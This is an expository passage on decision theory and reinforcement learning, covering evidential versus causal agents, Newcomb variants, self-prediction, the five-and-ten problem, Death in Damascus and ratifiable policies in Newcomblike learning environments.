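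For planning, the actualists are right, because an agent predicting what an act will lead to has to predict everything that follows, including its own behaviour. Possibilists can accept this, because their theory is about what she owes the student. The dispute usually assumes that there is a definite fact about what she would do, though *Probabilism* offers a solution that leaves her future open. A planner can instead assign a probability q to her writing the review if she agrees. If agreeing and writing it is worth 10, declining is worth 6, and agreeing but not writing it is worth 0, then agreeing has an expected value of 10q, and she should agree if q is above 0.6.

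She may treat q as fixed when she could change it. Suppose q is 0.2, but would rise to 0.8 if she promised the student, in front of colleagues, to do what she agreed to by a set date. If making the promise lowers the value of agreeing by 1, agreeing with the promise is worth 8 − 1 = 7, which is more than declining is worth. A sophisticated planner therefore has a reason to look for acts that change its later choices.

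### Learning a path with room for mistakes

Bellman's equation assumes perfect play from the next step on. An agent that learns by trial and error can't play perfectly, because it has to make some random moves to find out what they do. If it will really follow a policy π, the value of a state is an average over what it may do there:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) × Q(s, a)

Two standard learning methods differ on this point. After taking act a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in s′, each adjusts its estimate of Q(s, a) towards a target:

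- Q-learning: r + γ × maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)
- Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the act the agent actually chooses next

Sarsa's name comes from the sequence state, action, reward, state, action.

Researchers often compare the two methods on a *cliff-walking* task. The agent must cross a grid from one bottom corner to the other, and a cliff runs along the bottom edge between them. Each step gives a reward of -1, and falling off gives -100 and sends the agent back to the start. Both agents make a random move one time in ten. Q-learning learns the shortest path, which runs along the cliff edge. Sarsa learns a longer path further from the cliff, and gets more reward during training because the Q-learning agent's random moves keep taking it over the edge.

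A rough calculation shows why. The standard grid has ten squares directly above the cliff. On each one, the agent moves at random with probability 0.1, and a quarter of these moves take it over the edge. Its chance of falling on the way across is about 1 − 0.975¹⁰ = 0.22, which lowers its total reward by at least 22 on average. Walking one row higher takes only two more steps, and the agent then falls only if it slips downwards twice before it can correct itself. The shortest path would be best for an agent that never slipped, and both learners end up taking it if they gradually stop making random moves.

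*On-Policy Learning*, another section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook, shows how the best first move can depend on the rate of random moves. Going up leads to a part of the grid where mistakes are expensive:

| | Value of going right | Value of going up |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 19.48 | 23.28 |
| Sarsa, 10% random moves | 13.04 | 13.95 |
| Sarsa, 20% random moves | 9.27 | 7.90 |

Q-learning's values don't change with the exploration rate. They are the right ones to use if the agent will stop exploring after training. A robot that will keep exploring near a flight of stairs should use Sarsa's values instead.

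### Acts and policies as evidence

The learner's random moves carry no information about the grid. In the parasite example, what the agent does later may be evidence about a hidden state, and the agent then needs to decide whether to use that evidence now. Everitt and colleagues extend EDT and CDT to agents that act repeatedly. Write h for the history of acts and observations so far, e for the next observation, and u(e) for the utility that comes with it. The agent has a fixed lifetime, after which all values are 0. The three theories value an act a as follows:

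- Action-evidential: V(h, a) = Σₑ P(e | h, a) × [u(e) + V(hae)]
- Policy-evidential: V(h, a) = Σₑ P(e | h, a, π) × [u(e) + V(hae)]
- Causal: V(h, a) = Σₑ P(e | h, do(a)) × [u(e) + V(hae)]

Here hae is the history after a and e, and V(hae) is the value of the act the agent's policy gives at that point. The action-evidential agent conditions only on the act it is about to perform. The policy-evidential agent also conditions on π, which stands for everything its policy would have it do afterwards. Under all three theories, the agent must adopt a policy that gives the highest-valued act at every history, so it is a sophisticated planner.

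There could have been a fourth theory, in which a causal agent intervenes on its whole future policy. It would make the same predictions about the next observation. An intervention on a later act a′ reveals nothing about the hidden state. With one later step, this gives

P(e | h, do(a, a′)) = Σₛ P(s | h) × P(e | s, h, a) × Σₑ′ P(e′ | s, h, a, e, a′)

The last sum covers every possible later observation e′, so it equals 1, which leaves P(e | h, do(a)). The same argument works for any number of later steps, which is why Everitt and colleagues have only one causal theory.

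However, under their formula, past acts become part of the history, which all three agents treat as evidence. Suppose the illness in the kitten problem appears one step after the petting. Petting brings an immediate reward of 1. At the next step, the history includes the petting, so the probability of infection is 0.8, and the total is 1 + 0.8 × (−10) = −7. Leaving the kitten alone is worth 0.2 × (−10) = −2. The causal agent therefore does not pet the kitten, although it would if the illness appeared at the same time as the petting.

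Someone deciding whether to pet a kitten should not use the worry about parasites that they would have after petting it, even though that worry may be reasonable at that point. An agent can avoid this mistake by using its present beliefs about the hidden state to value the whole plan, which gives −4 for petting and −5 for not petting, as in the original problem. This is a different causal theory from the one in the formula, although both make the same prediction about the next observation. Everitt and colleagues' examples don't show the difference, because the first act in each is equally likely in every hidden state.

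### Newcomb's problem in two steps

In *Newcomb with precommitment*, the agent can first pay $300,000 to sign a contract that will cost it another $2,000 if it takes both boxes. If it signs, the predictor foresees that it will take only one box and puts the million in the opaque box. If it doesn't sign, the probabilities are the same as in the original problem.

| | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
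|---|---|---|---|
| Sign, take one box | 700,000 | 700,000 | 700,000 |
| Sign, take both | 699,000 | 699,000 | 699,000 |
| Refuse, take one box | 990,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Refuse, take both | 11,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |

The evidential agents refuse, since they expect to take one box anyway. The causal agent knows that it would take both boxes if it were free to, so it signs and pays for the contract, which restricts it to one. It would not sign after the prediction, when the contract could no longer affect what is in the box.

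But the causal agent undervalues the contract. It values refusing at $501,000 because it doesn't treat its later choice of both boxes as evidence about the prediction. If the contract cost $500,000, the agent would refuse and, with this predictor, could expect to leave with about $11,000.

In *Newcomb with looking*, the agent may look into the opaque box for free before it chooses:

| | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
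|---|---|---|---|
| Look, take one box | 500,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Look, take both | 501,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
| Don't look, take one box | 990,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Don't look, take both | 11,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
| Look, take one box only if it is full | 500,500 | 500,500 | 500,500 |
| Look, take one box only if it is empty | 500,500 | 500,500 | 500,500 |

The causal agent takes both boxes and doesn't care whether it looks. The evidential agents avoid looking because, once they have seen what is in the box, their choice gives them no further evidence about it, and they will take both boxes for the extra $1,000. An action-evidential agent would pay up to $489,000 (990,000 − 501,000) not to look, and a policy-evidential agent would pay up to $979,000.

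This seems to conflict with a theorem I. J. Good proved in 1967. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theorem is that an agent maximising expected utility will always seek free evidence relevant to its decision. But the proof doesn't cover an agent whose later choice is itself evidence about the state.

For the policy-evidential agent, looking and then taking one box is worth as much as not looking. But it can't adopt the first policy, because that policy isn't time-consistent. After seeing a full box, the agent would value taking both boxes at 1,001,000 and taking one at 1,000,000. A resolute agent could look and still take one box. Everitt and colleagues regard taking one box and being indifferent to looking as the winning move, but none of their three agents does this.

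### The parasite and the doctor

The two evidential theories give different answers in *sequential toxoplasmosis*, named after the disease that the cat parasite causes. The agent has the parasite with probability 0.5. It can see a doctor, who charges 4 and cures any infection. If it stays away, an infected agent falls ill at once with probability 0.8 and otherwise meets a kitten, while a healthy agent always meets the kitten. Infected agents pet the kitten with probability 0.8 and healthy ones with probability 0.2. An infected agent that meets the kitten falls ill afterwards. Petting has a payoff of 1 and illness a payoff of −10.

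Both evidential agents would leave the kitten alone. Of all the agents that stay away from the doctor, 2% (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2) are infected, meet the kitten and don't pet it, and 40% (0.5 × 0.8) are healthy and don't pet it. An agent that has met the kitten and left it alone is therefore infected with probability 0.02 / 0.42 = 1/21.

The action-evidential agent doesn't use this evidence until it meets the kitten. It expects to fall ill at once with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so staying away is worth

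0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−10/21) = −30/7 ≈ −4.29

This is worse than −4, so it sees the doctor. The causal agent does too, because it would pet the kitten, which makes staying away worth −4.4.

The policy-evidential agent takes into account from the start that it wouldn't pet a kitten. In the published calculation, this lowers the probability of falling ill at once from 0.4 to 10/31. (One line of the paper gives 20/31, but the final value uses the correct figure.) Staying away is then worth

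10/31 × (−10) + 21/31 × (−10/21) = −110/31 ≈ −3.55

and the agent doesn't see the doctor.

This result depends on a detail of the formal model that is unrelated to the kittens. The agent always acts twice, even if it falls ill at once. In that case the second act changes nothing, but a policy still has to specify it, and the model gives the specified act a probability of 1/2. To condition on the policy, the agent keeps only the courses of events in which it follows the policy. This removes half of the cases in which it falls ill at once, so the illness looks less likely.

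Let q be the probability of the idle act. The cases of immediate illness then have weight 0.4q, the cases in which the agent meets the kitten and leaves it alone have weight 0.42, and staying away is worth

−(10 + 200q) / (21 + 20q)

| Probability q of the idle act | Probability of infection | Value of staying away |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | −210/41 ≈ −5.12 |
| 0.5 (published) | 0.35 | −110/31 ≈ −3.55 |
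| 0.2 | 0.20 | −2 |
| 0.1 | 0.13 | −30/23 ≈ −1.30 |

If there is nothing to choose after falling ill, q should be 1. Staying away is then worth less than −4, so the policy-evidential agent also sees the doctor, and the two evidential theories no longer disagree. The policy-evidential agent stays away only if q is below 37/60, or about 0.62.

With q = 1, the policy of not petting kittens is slight evidence *for* infection, raising its probability from 0.5 to 0.51. Most infected agents never meet a kitten, so they comply with the policy automatically, while a fifth of the healthy agents break it. Everitt and colleagues give the opposite explanation, in which the agent reasons that it is probably healthy because it wouldn't pet a kitten.

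Their explanation needs a different kind of evidence, a disposition not to pet kittens, which an agent can have even if it never meets a kitten. The modeler has to specify what share of the infected agents that fell ill at once *would* have left a kitten alone. If the share is 20 per cent, the same as for infected agents that do meet a kitten, the disposition lowers the probability of infection to 0.2, staying away from the doctor is worth −2, and the agent has a good reason, by its own standards, not to go.

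We can't confirm that 20 per cent from any record of acts and observations, because nobody sees what those agents would have done. It is like the missing number in the exam example. The formula for the policy-evidential agent uses the probability of an irrelevant act instead of this number.

The agent can also exploit the substitution. Everitt and colleagues considered whether a policy-evidential agent might make rain look less likely by planning to do something improbable if it rained. They answered that most such plans would not be time-consistent, because the improbable act would usually not be the best one once it rained. But when the act makes no difference, every choice is equally good, so the plan is time-consistent. If the model gives one such act a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, the agent can plan to perform the second if it falls ill, which raises the value of staying away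 to −1.30. A modeler can prevent this by making the disposition a separate variable, with a probability for each hidden state, and conditioning on that instead of on acts that make no difference.

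## Predicting the choice one is about to make

The agents in these examples assign probabilities to their own acts. Before it decides, the agent with the kitten assigns probability 0.5 to petting it. An agent has to predict its later acts to plan, but philosophers disagree about whether it should also predict the act it is choosing now.

In 1977, Wolfgang Spohn argued that an agent should not predict the choice it is about to make. The formula for an act's expected utility uses P(o | a), the probability of each outcome given the act, but not P(a), the probability of the act itself. Spohn therefore saw "no sense in imputing probabilities for acts to the decision maker", in a passage that Hájek discusses in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*. Isaac Levi defended a similar view under the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". He allowed agents to predict other people's choices and their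 own future ones, but not the choice they are currently deliberating about.

In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz argues that an agent's probability for its own choice can be harmless even if it is useless for choosing. If the agent had good evidence yesterday about what it would choose today, it still has that evidence when it starts to deliberate, and so has no reason to discard the estimate. The estimate may also save time, because the agent need not look closely at an unattractive option that it will almost certainly reject. Hájek adds that a diner who is still deciding can judge that they are more likely to choose red wine than red wine followed by port, and more likely to choose either than a shot of petrol.

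### Bets on one's own acts

The more technical arguments rely on bets. If someone will pay up to 70 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it rains, we usually conclude that they give rain a probability of 0.7. Spohn argued that this test fails for one's own acts. Suppose act B is worth 4 more to the agent than act A, and someone offers a bet on A that costs 10 and pays 15. Taking the bet and performing A brings in an extra 5, so it beats B by 1. A bet that costs 4 and pays 6 has the same odds but brings in only 2, so the agent should refuse it and perform B. The agent's willingness to bet depends on the size of the gain, so we can't infer from it how probable the agent thinks A is.

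Levi considers an agent that prefers act a to act b and can also bet on a. If it takes the bet and performs a, it is certain to win, so it loses nothing by paying $1 for a bet that returns $1. If prices measure probabilities, the agent must be certain that it will perform a. Levi also held that an act is not a real option for an agent that is certain not to perform it. The agent would then have only one option, as would any agent choosing between a better act and a worse one. Rules of rational choice would never exclude anything, because the worse act would already not be an option.

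Hájek denies that certainty removes an option, since someone who is sure of ordering the red wine can still order the white. An agent can also be certain that it will choose rationally and still need to work out which choice that is. Rabinowicz objects that a good combination may contain a part that is bad by itself. A driver behind a slow car may be willing to swerve and accelerate, but not to accelerate if there is any doubt about the swerve. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, replies that a deliberating agent controls both parts of the combination and so has no such doubt.

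Spohn and Levi both assume that betting prices measure probabilities, which is the weakest step in their arguments. The assumption fails for the manager discussed earlier, whose advice could decide a promotion. It also fails in an example from Hájek, who is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but a bet that paid him a million dollars for doing so would keep him awake. Rabinowicz accepts that an agent has no fair price for bets on its current options, but concludes only that betting prices do not always measure probabilities.

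In his reply, Levi also defends a weaker thesis than his slogan suggests. He claims only that probabilities for one's options are "a useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation, not that they are incoherent. The dispute is then again about whether these probabilities have any use.

### Probabilities that follow from other beliefs

An agent may have these probabilities whether it wants them or not. Let E be any event that the agent thinks more likely given one act than given the other. The laws of probability then imply that

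P(a) = [P(E) − P(E | not a)] / [P(E | a) − P(E | not a)]

In the kitten problem, the probability of infection is 0.5 overall, 0.8 given petting and 0.2 given not petting. The probability of petting is therefore (0.5 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.5. An agent that refuses to assign this probability must give up one of the other three.

Levi accepts this consequence and holds that Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem, because an agent that gives a probability to the prediction also gives one to its own choice. This is hard to accept, because someone deciding whether to pet a kitten would have to stop believing that they have an even chance of being infected, though they have learned nothing new about their health. The ban avoids this problem only when the act is not evidence about the state, as when the woman has already read the forecast. Both terms in the denominator are then equal,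 so the formula gives no value for P(a).

James Joyce, in *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002), argues that CDT does not require agents to predict their own acts. P(a) does not appear in CDT's formula either, but an agent that follows CDT and believes the three figures about the parasite is still committed to a probability of petting. Joyce considers such beliefs harmless, because an agent's belief that it will perform an act helps to bring the act about.

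Liu and Price (2018) argue in *Deliberation and Prediction* that the dispute is largely about terminology, or about which model of an agent each side has in mind. A modeler can settle it case by case. If something else in the model is correlated with the act, the model needs a probability for the act. That probability should never count as a reason for or against performing the act.

### Acts with probability zero

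When an agent is certain not to perform a, P(o | a) is undefined, because the ratio that defines it is 0/0. Suppose the woman with the umbrella is certain to follow her policy of leaving it at home after a sunny forecast. The probability that she takes it after such a forecast is then 0, but she still needs to know that taking it would be worth 24.2 to tell that leaving it, at 91.6, is better. She can calculate the 24.2 because she has a separate model of what umbrellas do in each kind of weather. An agent couldn't calculate it from only a probability distribution over complete courses of events, including its own acts.

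Predicting its own choice is awkward for an agent that knows its own deterministic program. What a program does with a given input is a mathematical fact, and standard probability theory gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1. An ideal reasoner that knew its program and its input would therefore know its act before choosing it, and would assign every other act probability 0. A reasoner with limited time may not have worked out its act yet, but it faces the same problem once it has.

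Hájek would treat conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them by a ratio, so that P(o | a) can have a value to use in the calculation even when P(a) is 0. But the ratio also tied P(o | a) to the agent's other beliefs. Without that constraint, an agent that is certain it will leave the umbrella at home could believe that taking it would cause an earthquake and still obey the laws of probability.

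The more common solution is to give every act a small positive probability. The ratio then exists, but it depends entirely on the rare cases in which the agent does something unusual. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant give an example in *Embedded Agency*, an introduction to the problems of agents that are part of the world they reason about. An agent almost always takes the left path and goes right only if a cosmic ray damages its circuits. Suppose the left path is worth 5 and the right path is worth 10. The damage has probability 0.001, always sends the agent right, and reduces the payoff by 100. If the agent goes right, it must be damaged, so EDT values going right at 10 − 100 = −90 and going left at 5. The undamaged agent therefore always goes left, and going right is evidence of damage only because it does so.

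CDT gives the right answer here because choosing a path does not affect the cosmic ray. Going right is worth 10 − 0.1 = 9.9 and going left is worth 5 − 0.1 = 4.9. But CDT can give this answer only because the modeler has already specified which parts of the world the act influences.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that reasons by proof can make a similar mistake without any uncertainty at all. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, it can take $5 or $10 and cares only about money. The agent is a program A, and the world is a program U that pays out whatever A chooses. Each program can refer to the other's code:

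```
U():  return A()

A():  search all proofs up to some length for one showing that
          if A() = 5 then U() = x, and
          if A() = 10 then U() = y,
      for some x greater than y
      if the search finds one, return 5
      otherwise, return 10
```

The agent takes the $5 only if it can prove that the $5 is better. If its search for a proof is long enough, it always takes the $5, even though the $5 is not better.

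Let P be the statement "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0". In logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so any "if" statement with a false first part is true. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof of P.
2. The agent's search finds it, with x = 5 and y = 0, so A returns 5.
3. U returns whatever A returns, so U() = 5 and the first half of P is true.
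4. A() = 10 is false, so the second half of P is also true.
5. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true.
6. The agent's proof system can carry out steps 1 to 5 itself, so it can prove "if P is provable, then P".
7. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove P.
8. The search finds this proof, and the agent takes the $5.

Löb's theorem, from 1955, applies to formal systems that can reason about their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P", it can prove P. The system can therefore prove this conditional only for statements it can prove anyway, even though the conditional just means that the system's proofs are trustworthy.

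The proof uses a sentence S that means "if S is provable, then P". Suppose S is provable. The system can then prove that S is provable, and from these two facts it can prove P. So if S is provable, P is provable, and by assumption P is then true. But "if S is provable, then P" is S itself, so the system has proved S, and P follows.

The agent takes the $5, so the statement "if A() = 10 then U() = 0" is true in the logician's sense, because its "if" part is false. The mistake is to treat the statement as saying what *would* happen if the agent took the $10. CDT's founders wanted a counterfactual to answer that question. Demski and Garrabrant call such a result a *spurious proof*. More thought doesn't help the agent, because its choice makes the proof's conclusion true.

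The program above is biased, since it takes the $5 when it finds a proof and the $10 when it doesn't. A fairer program would search for any proof about what both acts lead to, shortest first, and take the better act. It would take the $10, because the proof that U returns whatever A returns is very short. But we could replace U with a program that does the same thing in a more complicated way. That proof would then get longer while the spurious ones hardly would, so the agent may find a spurious one first.

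People have no trouble taking the $10. Someone who knows they will take it may have odd ideas about taking the $5, such as that they would have to be blind to do it, but these ideas are harmless because the person is already making the right choice. The program is stuck taking the $5 because it has an equally odd idea about taking the $10. *Embedded Agency* uses the problem to show that we don't fully understand what it means to consider an act one won't perform, even when nothing else about the world is uncertain. It does not predict that future machines will often get stuck like this.

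### Acting unpredictably

One remedy is to keep the agent from proving what it will do. The agent first searches for a proof that it won't take the $10, and if it finds one, it takes the $10. If the proof system proves only truths, this search must fail, because the agent would make the proved statement false by taking the $10. Step 2 of the argument then no longer follows. A proof of P leads the agent to take the $5 only if the first search has failed, and if the first search is much longer than the second, no proof short enough for the second to find can show that the first failed.

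The version for agents that use probabilities is forced exploration, in which the agent performs every act with at least some small probability. If it faces similar choices often enough, it learns from experience that taking the $10 yields $10. *Embedded Agency* recommends a rule under which an agent that becomes too sure of its act performs a different one. The agent must not be able to tell when it is about to explore. If it could, it could treat the result as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices.

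An agent that occasionally acts at random will sometimes do the wrong thing on purpose. If it takes $5 instead of $10 one time in a hundred, it loses only 5 cents per choice on average, but the same habit could be disastrous near a cliff. Random trials can also mislead the agent, because an act may have different results when nobody expects it. Suppose an agent applies for a job as a security guard worth 50 to it, and the interviewer can read its program. Stealing on the job would bring in another 20. If the agent steals only on rare random occasions, the interviewer may hire it anyway, so it learns that stealing is worth 70 and honesty 50. If it then makes stealing its normal practice, the interviewer won't hire it, and it gets nothing.

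### Death in Damascus

So far, the agent's prediction of its own act has made an act impossible to evaluate or given it a false value, but the prediction can also change which act is actually better. Gibbard and Harper used an old story in which a man in Damascus learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. He can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death will wait in the city named in his appointment book, which nearly always names the city where the man will be.

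Suppose that escaping is worth 100, dying is worth 0, the journey to Aleppo costs 10, and the book is right with probability 0.99. Let p be the man's probability that he will go to Aleppo. Death is then in Aleppo with probability 0.99p + 0.01(1 − p) = 0.01 + 0.98p. Under CDT, going to Aleppo is worth 89 − 98p and staying in Damascus is worth 1 + 98p:

| Probability of going to Aleppo | Value of Aleppo | Value of Damascus |
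|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 64.5 | 25.5 |
| 0.75 | 15.5 | 74.5 |
| 1 | −9 | 99 |

The more certain he is that he will choose one city, the better the other looks. EDT doesn't have this difficulty, because it values each act on the assumption that he performs it. Aleppo is worth 1 − 10 = −9 and Damascus is worth 1, so he should stay in Damascus.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a test for such cases. A choice is *ratifiable* if it still looks best on the supposition that one has settled on it. Write d(a) for the decision to perform a. Then a is ratifiable if, for every other act b,

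Σₛ P(s | d(a)) × u(a, s) ≥ Σₛ P(s | d(a)) × u(b, s)

The test separates deciding from performing, since the agent has to imagine deciding on a and then doing b. Jeffrey wanted it to bring EDT into line with CDT in Newcomb's problem. If the agent has decided on one box, the opaque box is probably full, so taking one box has an expected value of 990,000 and taking both has 991,000. If the agent has decided on both, the values are 10,000 and 11,000. Taking both is better in each case, so it is the only ratifiable choice. But this assumes that the predictor foresees only the decision. If the predictor also foresees last-minute changes of mind, taking both boxes after deciding on one would still be evidence that the opaque box is empty.

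In the Damascus case, neither choice is ratifiable, so the test can't guide the man's decision. If he has settled on Aleppo, Damascus looks better by 108, and if he has settled on Damascus, Aleppo looks better by 88.

### Deliberating until the values stop changing

Brian Skyrms treated deliberation as a process in which the agent keeps revising the probabilities of its own acts. The agent calculates the value of each act, raises the probability of any act that is better than its current average, adjusts its beliefs about the state to match, and repeats the process.

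Suppose the man is 90 per cent sure that he will go to Aleppo. Aleppo is worth 0.8 and Damascus 89.2, so his current average is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 89.2 = 9.64. Damascus exceeds this average by 79.56. One simple rule is to add a hundredth of this excess to the probability of Damascus and then scale both probabilities so that they add up to 1. The probability of Aleppo falls to 0.9 / 1.7956 = 0.50. It falls to 0.48 and 0.46 in the next two rounds and approaches 0.449, where both cities are worth 45 and he has no reason to lean further either way.

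Arntzenius (2008) proves in *No Regrets* that such a resting point always exists if there are finitely many acts and states and small changes in the probabilities change the revised ones only slightly. With two acts, this is because a rule that turns each probability p between 0 and 1 into a new one without jumps must leave at least one value of p unchanged.

Deliberation may have several resting points. Suppose travel is free, and a friend who predicts as well as Death does will leave a gift in the city where she expects the man to go, worth 100 in Aleppo or 50 in Damascus. Going to Aleppo is then worth 1 + 98p and going to Damascus 49.5 − 49p. If he starts with p below 0.33, deliberation leads him to Damascus and he gets 49.5 on average, though he could have settled on Aleppo and got 99. Both choices are ratifiable. Arntzenius therefore adds that an ideal agent is always at the resting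 point with the highest utility. Schwarz, in *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)*, also prefers to accept only the best resting points, but mentions alternatives, such as accepting any that the agent could reach by deliberating.

### Egan's button

Andy Egan devised cases of this kind as counterexamples to CDT. In the best known, Johnny has a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to press it, but not if he is one himself. Arntzenius gives pressing a value of 10 if Johnny is not a psychopath and −100 if he is, and not pressing a value of 0. Johnny gives himself a 0.01 probability of being a psychopath, but this probability is 0.9 conditional on pressing and 0 conditional on not pressing.

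Under CDT, the expected value of pressing is 0.01 × (−100) + 0.99 × 10 = 8.9, so CDT seems to recommend pressing. Many people find this absurd, because pressing would show that he is almost certainly about to kill himself. Once he has decided to press, CDT also recommends against pressing, since its expected value is then 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 10 = −89.

The earlier formula shows where the 8.9 comes from. Johnny's three probabilities imply that he will press the button with probability 0.01 / 0.9 = 0.011. The case for pressing therefore depends on his being almost sure that he won't. If he keeps revising his beliefs, he stops when the probability that he is a psychopath is 1/11 and the probability that he presses is 10/99, or about 0.10. Both acts are then worth 0. (The paper prints −80 for the value after deciding and slightly different resting probabilities, but its own figures give these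 results.)

It is unclear what Johnny should then do. Arntzenius calls the result a *mixed decision*. In his view, the theory judges the probabilities with which an agent ends its deliberation, not its acts, which he admits is odd. He doesn't mean that Johnny should press the button with probability 0.10, since people seldom have a random device for making choices, and having one would add new options to the problem. In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) argues that the proposal also miscalculates expected utility in many of these cases, and tentatively prefers an alternative by Joyce.

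If both acts are worth 0, Johnny is permitted to press the button, which Egan's readers found absurd. Deliberating to a resting point answers the charge that CDT's advice must be withdrawn as soon as it is given, but not the complaint that nine out of ten people who press the button die. That complaint resembles the one about people who take both boxes and end up poorer. In *Smokers and psychos*, Ahmed (2010) argues that Egan's cases add nothing to whatever case Newcomb's problem already makes against CDT. Another response is to change the theory. *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* develops a causal theory whose advice does not depend on the probabilities the agent assigns to its own acts, so it needs no resting point.

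A later example by Ahmed is harder for defenders of deliberation to answer. Suppose the man in Damascus can pay 10 to let a coin choose his city, and Death's book cannot predict the coin. He would escape half the time, so after the average cost of travel and the fee, the coin would be worth 50 − 5 − 10 = 35. But when his deliberation settles, he values each city at 45, so he refuses the coin as a waste of 10. People who refuse it escape one time in a hundred. *Cheating Death in Damascus* concludes that CDT's hypotheses about what depends on the agent leave too much out.

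## When the environment responds to the policy and not only to the act

Suppose the makers of a self-driving car want to know whether it should drive carefully or aggressively. Each morning the car picks a style at random, and other drivers can't tell which. Careful days go better, because the drop in accidents outweighs the extra travel time. The makers then sell thousands of cars that always drive carefully. Other drivers learn that these cars never take risks, so they cut in front and ignore the cars' right of way. Journeys now take much longer than in the trial, and some of the safety benefit disappears.

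*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) opens with this example and cites reports of people bullying timid automated cars. The makers measured the effect of careful driving by a car that drives carefully half the time, but they needed to know what happens when the car always drives carefully. Confounding did not cause this mistake, since the car chose its style at random.

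Bell and colleagues model such cases with a *Newcomblike decision process*, an MDP in which the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a, π) and the reward r(s, a, π) depend on the policy π as well as on the state and the act. Both are defined even for acts that π never takes, so the model covers a single aggressive move by a car with a reputation for caution. The process is *continuous* if a small change in the policy changes the probabilities and rewards only slightly, which is realistic when others learn the policy by watching samples of behaviour.

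### When the better act belongs to the worse policy

In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability p that the agent will take one box. Taking one box pays 10 with probability p and otherwise nothing. Taking both pays 15 with probability p and otherwise 5. The car's problem is similar if taking one box corresponds to holding its place in traffic and taking both corresponds to giving way.

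| p | One box | Both boxes | Average under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

For any fixed p, taking both boxes is worth 5 more. But the policy as a whole is worth

p × 10p + (1 − p) × (5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p

so the agent does best by always taking one box.

If the agent raises p by 0.01, it loses 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 because it takes the worse act slightly more often, and it gains 0.01 × 10 = 0.10 because the predictor gives more whichever act the agent takes. Q-learning and Sarsa compare acts under the current policy, so they count only the loss. An agent that starts by choosing at random earns 7.5 on average, learns that taking both boxes is better, and ends up with 5.

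Bellman's equation fails for the same reason. Under the best policy, the acts are worth 10 and 15, so the equation would give the state a value of 15, but it is worth only 10. An agent that always took both boxes to get the 15 would change the payoffs and get 5. The only policy that satisfies the equation is the worst one, p = 0.

This model can also express the difference between the predictor and the parasite, which the CDT formula couldn't. The predictor's behaviour changes with π, while half of all agents have the parasite whatever their policy. An agent that chooses the best policy will therefore take one box and pet the kitten.

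### What a learner can settle on

Jeffrey's test of ratifiability distinguishes deciding on an act from performing it. Here the policy corresponds to the decision, and the act drawn from it corresponds to the performance. A policy is *strongly ratifiable* if, given that the environment is responding to that policy, every act it takes with positive probability has the highest value of all acts. It is *weakly ratifiable* if those acts are equally good, even if an act it never takes would be better.

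Bell and colleagues prove that if a learner's policy approaches a limit, the limit is strongly ratifiable in every state the learner keeps visiting. They assume that the learner eventually chooses almost only the acts it values most, and that its estimates become accurate. The learner would drop an inferior act once its estimates were accurate, and it would discover any better act through continued exploration. In continuous environments, the estimates of Q-learning and Sarsa do become accurate if the learner never stops exploring and uses suitable learning rates.

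If the learner doesn't keep exploring forever, the policy it converges to need only be weakly ratifiable. Every deterministic policy is weakly ratifiable, so a learner that started by taking one box and never tried taking both could keep earning 10.

Every continuous environment has at least one strongly ratifiable policy, by a fixed-point argument like the one for deliberation. But it may be a bad one. The table compares the best and the strongly ratifiable policies in four of the paper's problems:

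| Problem | Best policy | Strongly ratifiable policies |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | always one box: 10 | always both boxes: 5 |
| Coordination | always A: 2 | always A: 2; always B: 1; A with probability 1/3: 0.67 |
| Balance | A with probability 0.505: 0.50 | always A: −24 |
| Loss-averse rock-paper-scissors | always the same move: 0 | each move with probability 1/3: −3 |

In the coordination problem, the agent meets an opponent that uses the same policy, and gets 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B and 0 otherwise. In the balance problem, the reward for A is always 1 higher than for B, but both rewards are reduced by 100 × (p − ½)², where p is the probability that the agent chooses A. The last problem is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that again uses the agent's probabilities, with a reward of 1 for a win and −10 for a loss. An agent that always plays rock always draws, because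 its opponent also always plays rock. The mixed policies in the coordination problem and in rock-paper-scissors are the worst possible policies.

Ratifiable policies can also be good. If Death can read the probabilities in a man's policy but can't predict the result of his random choice, choosing each city with probability one half is both the best policy and the only ratifiable one.

### Learners that never settle

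A learner may not converge to a policy. An *ε-greedy* learner takes the act it currently values most, except for a small probability ε of exploring. In the Death in Damascus problem, it can never come close to choosing each city with equal probability, so it never settles if it keeps exploring. It might still spend half its days in each city, and a log of its choices would look like the best policy. But Death could predict its choice at any given moment and would nearly always catch it.

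A *softmax* learner can mix because it chooses each act with a probability proportional to exp(Q / temperature). It lowers the temperature over time. Bell and colleagues tested one on a version in which the reward for being caught in Aleppo is 5 instead of 0. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3. In runs of 5,000 steps, the learner reliably approached this policy if the temperature fell slowly enough.

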